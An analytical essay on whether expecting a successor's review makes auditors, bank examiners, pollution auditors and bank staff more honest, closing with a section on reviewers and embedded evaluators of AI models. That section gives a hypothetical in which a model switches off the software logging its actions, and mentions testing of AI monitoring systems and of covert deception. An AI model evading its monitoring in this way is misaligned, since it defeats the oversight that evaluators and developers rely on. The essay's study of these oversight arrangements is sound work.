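Research from Italy gives Pitt more support. Italian companies must change both their audit firm and their audit partner, but on different schedules. If a firm may keep a client for nine years and a partner for seven, the first partner can serve a full term, but the second has only two years before the firm must leave. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2025) compares partners with longer and shorter terms ahead of them under these rules.

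Clients whose partner had the shorter term got lower-quality audits. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* had predicted this because such a partner has less reason to get to know the client. She has fewer years to benefit from the effort, her predecessor does not pass on enough of what he knows, and her successor does not monitor her closely enough.

These partners have short terms, so they have to decide whether to learn how the client works in the first place, whereas a Chinese partner in her fifth year already knows and only has to decide whether to use that knowledge. The result therefore resembles the poor lending by Indian officers near the end of their postings more than it contradicts the rise in Chinese audit adjustments.

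## Laboratory experiments on rotation and expected review

It is hard to tell from audit records whether a departing partner fears her successor, because other things about her position change at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign who is about to leave a client and who expects an inspection. Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, randomly assigned both conditions to experienced American auditors to test whether Biggs or Pitt was right about the last year before rotation.

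Winn recruited 98 auditors from two of the four largest accounting firms and one regional firm. Of these, 63% were partners, and two-thirds had been through a PCAOB inspection of at least one client. The analysis excludes seven people who failed a check on whether they had taken in the instructions and six who gave extreme answers, leaving 85.

Each participant played a partner with between 1,700 and 1,900 hours to divide among three clients. Client Y was a large manufacturer that had taken 1,440 of the partner's hours the year before. Client X was smaller and had taken 352. Client Z was a company the partner would take over in future, so any time spent on it was preparation. Some participants learned that they would have to give up Client Y the next year, while the others expected to keep it. Winn told some participants that their firm rated the chance of a PCAOB inspection of Client Y as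 low, and told the others that the firm rated it as high. The instructions also stated that if the partner rotated off, the incoming partner would review her work.

### Departing auditors moved their hours to the next client

| Auditor's position | Chance of inspection | Participants | Change in hours on Client Y | Hours on Client Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps Client Y | Low | 23 | −28 | 71 |
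| Leaves Client Y | Low | 18 | −62 | 85 |
| Keeps Client Y | High | 23 | +41 | 42 |
| Leaves Client Y | High | 21 | −7 | 99 |

Leaving reduced the time planned for Client Y by 41 hours, or about 3% of the previous year's total, averaged over both levels of inspection risk. A high risk of inspection increased the planned time by 62 hours, or about 4%. These effects are roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, and both are statistically significant.

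Auditors who were leaving and faced a likely inspection had one reason to cut their hours and another to add some, and the two roughly cancelled out. The likely inspection did not remove the incentive to cut. Leaving reduced the hours spent on Client Y by 34 when an inspection was unlikely and by 48 when it was likely, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Auditors who were keeping the client also cut 28 hours, so rotation can explain at most 34 hours of the 62-hour fall in the second row. By a rough calculation from the published averages, those 34 hours would not be statistically significant alone. The evidence that rotation reduces effort comes from combining the groups with low and high inspection risk.

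The departing auditors planned to work about as many hours overall as those who were staying. They gave Client Z an average of 93 hours, compared with 56 among those who were staying, and this difference accounts for nearly all the time that Client Y lost. But the departing auditors were due to take over Client Z the next year, while the others would do so at some later date. They may have shifted their time more because they were gaining Client Z than because they had lost interest in Client Y. In a real office, auditors who change clients usually have both reasons.

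Pitt's prediction therefore did better than Biggs's, but the successor may still have had an effect. Rotation both ended the auditor's future with the client and brought in a colleague who would read the file, and Winn could observe only the net result. If leaving by itself cut 80 hours and expecting the successor's review restored 40, the data would look much the same as if leaving cut 40 and nobody thought about the successor. To separate the two effects, some participants would have to leave a client whose file nobody was going to review.

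### The test of candour left little room for an effect

Anticipated discovery is mainly about disclosure, and these participants had no old mistake to disclose. The closest they came was deciding whether to correct a client's accounts. Their audit team believed that Client Y had set aside $500,000 too little for unpaid customer bills, with a plausible range of $400,000 to $600,000. The client's finance chief opposed any correction. Winn asked participants whether they would propose one, and how large.

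Neither rotation nor inspection risk made a detectable difference. The average proposal ranged from $426,000 to $461,000 across the four groups, with refusals counted as zero. However, 94% of participants proposed a correction, and many chose $500,000, which the instructions described as the most likely figure. With so little variation, the result does little to explain why Chinese partners required more audit adjustments in their final year. Winn suggests that those partners may have feared government inspectors, because China's Ministry of Finance uses the size of adjustments to decide which audits to inspect.

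In a questionnaire after the experiment, Winn asked how hard departing partners work on real audits. The average answer was 0.16 on a seven-point scale where zero meant no change, a slight but statistically significant increase in effort. Yet the participants who were leaving in the experiment had just planned to do less. Participants may have been reluctant to criticize their own profession, and a regulator who asked partners whether rotation keeps them careful would have the same difficulty interpreting their answers.

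### More time on the paper record

Winn also asked participants how they would divide their time on Client Y among eight activities.

| Activity | Hours if keeping the client | Hours if leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting work and conclusions | 135 | 157 |
| Reviewing the financial statements | 250 | 220 |
| Planning the audit | 227 | 204 |
| Talking to the client's management | 152 | 133 |
| Reviewing the team's tests of the accounts | 230 | 234 |

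The remaining activities hardly changed. Overall, the two groups used their time differently to a statistically significant degree, but no difference in a single activity would remain significant after the usual correction for eight comparisons. In *Audit effort affected by partner rotation and board inspections, study finds* (Niccum, 2021), a university news report on the version published that year, Winn says that expecting rotation made auditors spend less time on testing. The 2014 figures show no such fall.

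The extra documentation may be the only sign that departing auditors were thinking of their successor, who will read it. They could be helping her learn about the client or protecting themselves against her questions. They can do either without admitting anything, and a partner can spend 22 more hours explaining why her conclusions were reasonable without checking whether they were right.

A high risk of inspection also led auditors to plan more hours of documentation, and no other activity showed a significant increase. The share of time spent on each activity did not change significantly, though, so some of the added hours probably went to the audit itself. Winn assumes that documentation does less for the current audit than other work, partly because partners at large firms said so. If that is right, the threat of inspection improves the record more than the work behind it. But even a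 record written to protect the auditor gives a successor more hard information to check.

### Review by a colleague and inspection by an outsider

The incoming partner may have had little influence because other people were already checking the work. A second partner in the firm must approve every audit, and the firm's own inspectors examine some of them afterwards, so one more reader from the same firm adds little. The PCAOB can impose penalties and report suspected crimes to the Justice Department. It also publishes serious faults, though without naming the client. Former employees of one large firm said the firm fined partners $50,000 for every such fault in their audits. Winn's participants rated the importance of doing well in a PCAOB inspection compared with internal and peer reviews, and their average answer was 1.4 on a scale from −3 (much less important) to +3 (much more important).

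So a colleague's review could well deter less than an outsider's. The firm may also prefer the colleague to settle any problem privately, since a public correction could lead to a lawsuit.

The experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from the inspector being an outsider, because the inspector could also punish, while the instructions set no particular penalty for what the incoming partner might find. A colleague might deter as well as a regulator if her findings affected her predecessor's pay, and an outsider with no power might deter no better than a colleague. A fair comparison would give the inspector and the incoming partner the same chance of finding an error and the same power to punish it.

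Evidence from Korea suggests that an outside successor is not enough. Companies there had to change audit firms after six years, so a competitor would take over the client. Winn cites a study by Bae, Kallapur and Rho, who found that the hours auditors spent on a client fell in the three years before the change. But Korean rules also prevented clients from dismissing their auditors during those years, which could explain the fall equally well.

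Niccum reports a suggestion from Winn's work that the PCAOB inspect more audits from partners' final years. The threat of inspection would then be greatest when partners are most tempted to shift their attention to the next client.

### How planned hours compare with real audits

Participants answered anonymously about imaginary companies, so nobody could lose a client or a reputation by choosing badly. Client Y also took up about 80% of the partner's previous year, roughly five times the hours the median American engagement partner gave a client, so a real partner can probably prepare for her next client without taking much time from any of the others.

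The result is in the same direction as the fall in real partners' hours late in their terms. Winn also found that the fall in the experiment was statistically significant among partners but not among the more junior auditors, who had less experience of the decision.

But Winn's participants worked without an incoming partner. In real firms, a successor who shadows the audit may make up for the lost hours. Gipper and colleagues found no decline in audit quality over a partner's term, so a client does not necessarily get a worse audit when its partner spends 3% less time on it.

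### Experiments in which nobody inherits a file

Other experiments have tested rotation without giving the successor anything to find. In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) had participants play managers and auditors under rules that required rotation, retention of the auditor for a time, both, or neither. Auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in favour of management when they had to rotate. Without rotation, many managers chose to keep the same auditor and received more favourable reports. These long relationships also had a benefit, because the managers invested more.

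Winn points out that the experiment by Dopuch and colleagues held auditors' effort constant, so it could not detect shirking before handover. It also compared sets of rules, rather than comparing an auditor's last period with her earlier ones. In their abstract, Dopuch and colleagues link the favourable reports to long relationships and do not mention any auditor checking a predecessor's work. The result is best read as evidence about the effect of ending a relationship.

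The German government's plan to rotate officials to guard against corruption prompted Abbink to test the idea with a bribery game in *Staff Rotation* (1999), later published as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). In each of thirty rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer an official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency, and the official received three times the amount if she accepted. She then made either an honest decision, which paid the firm and the official 36 talers each, or a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. The instructions did not mention bribery.

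The corrupt decision cost the official 6 talers, so it made sense for her mainly as a way to earn future bribes. Abbink compared 18 pairs who had stayed together in an earlier experiment with 54 people who changed partners at random every round. The average offer was 44% lower among those who changed partners, at 1.65 talers compared with 2.93 in the fixed pairs. Officials who changed partners made the corrupt decision in 14% of rounds, compared with 43% in the fixed pairs. They also returned the favour less often when they received an offer.

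A successor in this game could discover nothing, because players never learned what other pairs had done and the official left no file behind. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings, but this risk was the same with and without rotation, so the whole reduction came from breaking up the pairs. Rotation can evidently reduce favouritism a great deal even when nobody fears a successor. A fall in corruption after a real office starts rotating its staff is therefore not in itself evidence of anticipated discovery. The game also has no equivalent of an incumbent's last six months, since partners changed every round.

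Later bribery experiments differ on how rotation works, but they too focus on the relationship between briber and official. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were more likely to take a stranger's bribe and give nothing in return. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, removed that possibility by studying officials who had committed to returning the favour. In that setting, rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes.

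In a newer auditing experiment, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey paired 226 college students as managers and auditors for twenty rounds. Half kept the same partner and half changed partners. Thomson Reuters reported that without rotation, sceptical auditors were much less likely than trusting ones to choose a low-effort audit, but the pattern reversed when auditors had to rotate. According to the International Federation of Accountants, a low-effort audit was the auditor's best choice if the manager reported cautiously and the worst if the manager did not. A careless auditor was therefore at risk from the current manager's behaviour, not from discovery by a later auditor.

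I know of no experiment that directly varies whether an incumbent expects her successor to inspect her work. Second inspections of field inspectors' work come closer, but the second inspector does not usually take over the job. A direct test could let participants make a costly mistake early, then tell everyone that they will leave. A random half would learn that the next person will check their records and that anything she finds will reduce their pay. The other half would learn that the next person starts with an empty file. If fear of what the successor will find matters, more people in the first group should report the mistake before they leave.

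## Bank examiners, back-checked inspectors and compulsory leave

For decades, American bank examiners have worked on a schedule that lets them know who will examine each bank next. A bank with a state licence is supervised by the state's banking department and by a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it has not. At most of these banks the state and federal agencies take turns, so a state examiner knows that a federal examiner will arrive in a year or so and could find any problem the state examiner overlooked.

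Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used these turns to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank. Both kinds review the bank's loans, meet its managers and give it a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5. CAMELS stands for the six things they assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and stop it from opening branches or merging.

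### How the alternation works

Federal law requires a bank examination every twelve months, or every eighteen for smaller banks. To spare banks from two examinations in the same year, a 1994 act led to rules that let a state examination replace a federal one. During the study period, only banks rated 1 or 2 were eligible. The Federal Reserve alternated with the states at member banks with assets below $10 billion, and the FDIC alternated with them at non-member banks with assets below $250 million. The FDIC and the states examined larger non-member banks jointly, but one agency led the examination and assigned the rating.

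These rules determine which agency examines a bank next, but they don't specify the individual examiner. The same state examiner could return two or three years later and find out how her federal counterpart had assessed the bank.

Because the agencies alternate by calendar, neither should regularly examine banks in worse condition than the other does. Agarwal and colleagues compared successive ratings of each bank from 1996 to 2010, allowing for conditions in each quarter. They left out the roughly 10% of eligible banks that showed no alternation.

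### Federal examiners gave worse ratings

Moving from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the usual standard deviation in that bank's own ratings. Most ratings stayed the same from one examination to the next, so the difference is easier to see in the ratings that did change.

| Banks | Downgrades by federal examiners | Downgrades by state examiners | Upgrades by federal examiners | Upgrades by state examiners |
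|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| Alternating with the FDIC | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| All | 62% | 38% | 45% | 55% |

According to the manuscript's abstract, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, but the pooled shares give a ratio of about 1.6. The Federal Reserve's ratio was well above that and the FDIC's was slightly below. Federal examiners made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse.

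Average ratings worsened at federal examinations and partly recovered at state ones. Agarwal and colleagues infer that state examiners were undoing federal decisions. State examiners may instead have raised some ratings because banks had fixed what the federal examiner criticised, but that would not explain why federal examiners tended to lower the rating again at the next federal examination.

Stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Some evidence favours the federal examiners. Banks with a wider gap between their past federal and state ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble later, and a gap one standard deviation wider raised the likelihood by 40%. However, the study defines serious trouble as a rating of 4 or 5, which federal examiners helped to assign, so the test is partly circular. Comparing the gap with bank failures avoids this problem. The gap was wider in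 states where more banks failed, but this is only a correlation between states. The 2013 abstract says that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, while the published abstract by Agarwal and colleagues says only that it may.

Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve Banks, and so for one of the agencies they were comparing, when they circulated an earlier draft, as the address on a letter from the state supervisors' association shows (CSBS, 2012). This is a reason to be careful with the interpretation that state examiners were too soft, though it does not invalidate the ratings data.

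### Why state examiners stayed lenient

State examiners knew that a stricter federal examiner would come next and still gave better ratings than federal examiners did, so this knowledge was clearly not enough to close the gap. They might have been even more lenient if no federal examiner had been coming. The study cannot rule this out, because it has no comparable state examinations without a federal one afterward.

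One reason may be that the two agencies had different goals. The gap widened by around 50% when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and by around 20% when house-price growth was one standard deviation lower. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that state regulators worried about local jobs and lending. A state examiner whose employer wants to protect local banks has little to fear if a federal examiner shows that she protected them.

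State examiners may also have missed problems, and the prospect of discovery can't make examiners report problems they haven't noticed. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training and in those with more experienced examiners. It was also smaller where more examiners went on to jobs in finance, which the researchers treat as a sign of ability.

That last result also counts against the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for banks, since leniency should then have been greater where more examiners moved to bank jobs. A 2012 version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of the gap to the industry's influence over its regulators. The 2013 manuscript found no support for corruption as an explanation.

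Even an examiner who cared about her reputation might not have felt threatened by her successor. The gap was largest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. If a state examiner gives the managers a 2 and a federal examiner gives them a 3 a year later, the federal examiner may be stricter, or the managers may have got worse. Neither rating proves the other wrong, just as a successor at the Indian bank could not prove that her predecessor had misjudged a farmer's character.

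The study also gives no sign that a federal downgrade harmed the state examiner who had previously rated the bank. Agarwal and colleagues collected examiners' career histories to count moves into private finance, but did not test whether such downgrades affected anyone's career. A federal agency could stop accepting a state's examinations, but this would have punished the whole department, and the agencies based the decision on the type of reports a state produced, its budget and its accreditation. If examiners faced no personal penalty, the model of the Argentine officers would also predict that state examiners stay lenient.

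Expecting a successor can also make a report too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a federal examiner who expects a lenient state examiner to follow might downgrade a bank too early. Part of the measured gap between federal and state ratings would then come from federal severity.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared banks in the two years before and the two years after alternation began. State and federal examiners had previously supervised these banks at the same time. The study matched them with similar nationally chartered banks and savings institutions, whose supervision did not change in this way. Once the agencies began taking turns, the alternating banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. The prospect of a federal examiner next year therefore did not fully replace having one involved every year. This comparison depends on the assumption that the stricter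 agency had prevailed when both were present.

### The banks prepared for the federal examiner

Banks reported more overdue loans, held more capital and made less profit under the federal agency than under the state. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examination. Agarwal and colleagues call this "window-dressing", which usually means making accounts look better than they should, but in their introduction they describe the early changes as the same effects that followed federal examinations. If so, banks were admitting more bad loans before the examiner could find them, which would be closer to anticipated discovery. The manuscript does not include the estimates, so the direction of the early changes remains uncertain.

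The banks responded to the schedule, and a bad federal rating cost them money. The examiners who faced no known penalty remained lenient.

### Back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat

A back-check is a second inspection of a sample of cases to test the first inspector's report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to add back-checks to its system of private environmental audits, along with several other changes. They describe this work in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

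Under the ordinary system, a plant that might pollute heavily had to choose and pay an auditor to measure its emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the regulator. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average, so auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

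On paper, the system already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. Duflo and colleagues do not say how strictly the regulator enforced the limit. Even with strict enforcement, there would have been little risk of the next firm exposing false reports. That firm also had to please the plant, and a reputation for exposing other auditors was unlikely to attract clients. It would also have measured emissions in a later year, and those measurements could not prove that earlier readings were false.

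The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed audit, which differed from the usual one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew this might happen.
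- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Late in the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants that had ordinary audits, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the regulator. Duflo and colleagues could then compare what auditors reported under each system with the emissions the colleges measured.

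| Type of audit | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
| Reformed | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Under the ordinary system, auditors also tended to choose figures just below the limit. For particles in smoke, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Under the reformed system, 39% of auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the back-checks, so some falsification probably continued. These percentages are derived from the estimates in the article's statistical model.

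Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed one. The improvement therefore cannot be due entirely to honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at plants with ordinary audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, mainly against plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few plants with ordinary audits had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of such values reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

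### Why Gujarat does not isolate the fear of being checked

Every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. An auditor might have become honest because she expected a back-check, because the plant could no longer dismiss her, or because she could now afford to take the measurements. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. They also argue that some parts would do little alone. For instance, back-checks would be a weak deterrent if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work.

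The package improved reports before the scheme stated any penalty for inaccuracy. In the first year, auditors received the same pay whatever the back-checks found, yet from the start they reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed group. They may have worried that the regulator would exclude them later, but random assignment and central payment could also explain the improvement.

When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its existing trend. Reports under the ordinary system showed no such jump. This suggests that a financial penalty for inaccuracy added to the effect of being checked. But all auditors in the scheme got the new pay at the same time, so the estimate depends on how reported pollution, which had been falling, would otherwise have changed.

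The late back-checks of plants with ordinary audits came closest to a separate test. Auditors who had recently had one of these plants checked then reported more accurately at ordinary plants, although their pay had not changed and the plants could still dismiss them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these auditors had realised that someone might now check any of their work. The researchers call the evidence tentative, and they did not choose all the ordinary plants for back-checks at random. If the finding is right, expecting to be checked changed what auditors reported, even though they could not have known of any consequence of the back-checks.

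The inspectors from the engineering colleges were a greater threat to auditors than ordinary successors were. Their colleges held a different class of licence and could not take over the plants' audits, so the inspectors had no clients to please and no auditor would succeed them. They usually came within about ten days, while the first reading was still a fair basis for comparison. If the 20% risk of a check applied independently to each set of readings, an auditor who filed ten false sets would also have about an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

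But unlike a successor, the back-checkers had not inherited the work, so they would not take the blame if they let an error pass. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if such a scheme lasted longer than two years.

### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks also use a much shorter handover to detect fraud. In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the Federal Reserve expects banks to keep staff in certain jobs away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. A wire-transfer clerk's annual holiday can serve this purpose, as long as somebody else does her work while she is gone.

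The Federal Reserve issued the guidance after illegal activity had caused large trading losses. It revised the document in October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk. Under the guidance, each bank should identify its own sensitive posts, especially those whose holders can carry out transactions, sign for the bank or alter its records. The FDIC's advice is broader. According to BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*, its examination manual says that every bank should have such a policy for its officers and employees generally.

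Both regulators give the same reason, that most embezzlement requires the embezzler's constant presence. Suppose a clerk steals one customer's deposit, covers the gap with a second customer's money, and then covers that gap with a third's. She has to keep moving money and answering complaints. If she goes away, a customer calls about a missing payment, and her replacement looks into it.

The conditions in the guidance follow from this reasoning. The absence must last long enough for pending transactions to clear, because a false entry may cause no trouble until someone has to settle it. The bank must cut off the employee's remote access, and it should stop colleagues from carrying out her instructions, so that she cannot maintain a fraud while she is away. Most importantly, another employee must process her daily work, because an absence in which it piles up would not meet the requirement.

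The substitute is likely to notice a deception that needs daily attention, but much less likely to notice one that doesn't, such as an over-generous risk grade that a loan officer gave a furniture maker six months earlier. She also hands the job back after two weeks, so she has less reason than a permanent successor to search old files for problems that might later become her own.

Compulsory leave may deter fraud too, because employees know in advance that a substitute will come. But unlike a loan officer with a bad loan, an embezzler gains little by reporting the problem before the substitute finds it, since she can expect to lose her job and perhaps face prosecution either way. The rule would therefore work mainly by discouraging people from starting frauds that need their constant attention. Someone who had already taken money might also try to repay it before her leave.

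The guidance allows a bank to move people between jobs instead of sending them on leave, and suggests continuous rotation for smaller institutions that would find two-week absences a burden. Managers may also grant exceptions, as long as they document them and tell the internal auditors. An employee with something to hide has a strong reason to seek an exception.

The Federal Reserve presents all this as prudent practice and cites no measurement of how much fraud compulsory leave detects or prevents. A bank could count the frauds discovered while employees were away, but that would leave out any the rule had deterred. To measure deterrence too, it would need to compare similar offices with and without the rule, and search equally hard for fraud in both.

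## Whether scheduled handover could discipline reviewers of AI models

A reviewer of an AI model leaves a file that someone else could inspect, much as an auditor leaves working papers. She gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and records how many it completes. She also keeps transcripts of what the model wrote and which tools it used at each step. Some transcripts contain anomalies, meaning behaviour the test wasn't designed to produce, such as the model finding the answer key. She has to judge whether each one reflects the model or a fault in the test. Her employer then publishes a report.

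Suppose a reviewer runs one test 400 times in March, and in three runs the model switches off the software that logs its actions. She blames the set-up, drops the three runs, and reports that the model never tried to evade monitoring. In June she sees a newer model do the same thing and realises that the three runs were probably genuine evasion. She can correct the March report or say nothing.

The three dropped transcripts are hard information, but her feeling that the model's reasoning sounded evasive is soft information. She could also leave out a test she abandoned or a setup in which the model scored higher. If she never opened most of the transcripts, nobody will know unless the software records what she read.

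Outside reviewers have already found errors of this kind in a developer's own work. METR (2026), a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report by the AI company Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". The miscount may have been an innocent slip. METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in October 2025, so Anthropic's staff had some reason to expect an outside reader, but the error still got through.

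A developer may also remove material from a report before it is published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR had kept the right to say so. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

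### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on those terms and would publish its results. Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has other income to protect, like a Chinese audit partner who hopes to keep her client.

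OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. The table is based on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
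| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward; the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities within the access it agrees with OpenAI |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

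These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

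The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. The leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets up no common auditor or single way of testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since described its four pilots as part of keeping this commitment.

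The accord's four commitments do not limit how long an auditor may stay or require an old auditor to give its files to a new one. Transluce's published terms contain neither rule, although they let its staff read many transcripts from OpenAI's earlier tests. Annual audits in Illinois are not due until 2028, so they provide no evidence yet of how auditors behave. If the same firm does the audit every year, there is no successor to check its files.

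### Five conditions

The evidence from banks and audit firms suggests that a reviewer will fear her successor only under certain conditions:

1. She knows roughly when the handover will come, and it is real.
2. She leaves a record that the successor can read and re-run.
3. The organisation can trace each judgement to a person or a small team.
4. Confessing a mistake costs her less than having a successor expose it.
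5. The successor is free to report what she finds.

How far current practice meets them depends on who does the reviewing.

### Developers' own staff

A developer's employees can leave the best record. They have the model, the test software and the training data, and the company can see who ran each test. A successor at the same company could therefore repeat the March test exactly.

The weaker conditions are the date and the penalties. The accord calls for each company to have an internal team check its controls, but sets no term for the team's members. Without a schedule, the reviewer who dropped the three runs may go on to test the next model herself, and then nobody else has a reason to open the March file.

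Penalties inside these companies are hard to observe, but one dispute suggests how staff may see them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the three wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". Even if OpenAI's account is correct, a reviewer who believes the employees' account will expect to be penalized for confessing, at least to an outsider.

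An internal successor also reports to managers who want to release the model. Under the accord, each company is to have a board committee that receives reports from both internal and external reviewers. If a successor can bypass those managers and write to the committee directly, the fifth condition is easier to meet.

Outsiders who take a fresh look at this work do find problems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses, according to a summary on METR's website. The summary doesn't indicate that Anthropic's staff already knew of the weaknesses, so it isn't evidence that they had hidden anything.

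### Outside evaluators

Apollo and Transluce know when their pilots will end, but no other evaluator is due to take over their files. Transluce also expects to return in early 2027, and OpenAI decides whether to approve its staff and its requests for more access. An evaluator who wants a second visit has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Transluce has some protection from this pressure because it takes no payment from OpenAI and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

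METR already reviews the same developers repeatedly. METR (2025) planned periodic assessments of AI companies, and its reviews of Anthropic build on one another. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on non-public material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. A new evaluator would have had to ask those questions again. Keeping the same evaluator avoids this repetition, but the benefit would shrink if each evaluator gave its complete file to the next.

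At present, a reviewer's files could not easily pass to a successor. Some developers keep no copy of an evaluator's tests. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, one developer said evaluators could ask it to retain nothing, where that was technically possible. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. Deletion protects the evaluator's test questions, but it can leave the evaluator with the only copy of the evidence.

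The evaluator may then restrict access further. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see what the model wrote, and that each evaluation has its own secret copy of the test software. A colleague taking over the file would need new permission to open it.

These restrictions help with attribution because METR knows who could have seen a transcript, though its public reports carry only the organisation's name. If a later reviewer found the three dropped runs, METR's reputation would suffer, but the earlier reviewer would face consequences only if METR traced the mistake to her and remembered it.

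METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses in handling confidential information, reviews each one, and encourages staff to report lapses. It could keep a similar log for missed anomalies, which could make mistakes less damaging for evaluators to admit. There are no published figures on what happens to evaluators' careers after they confess to a mistake or someone else exposes it, so the fourth condition remains untested.

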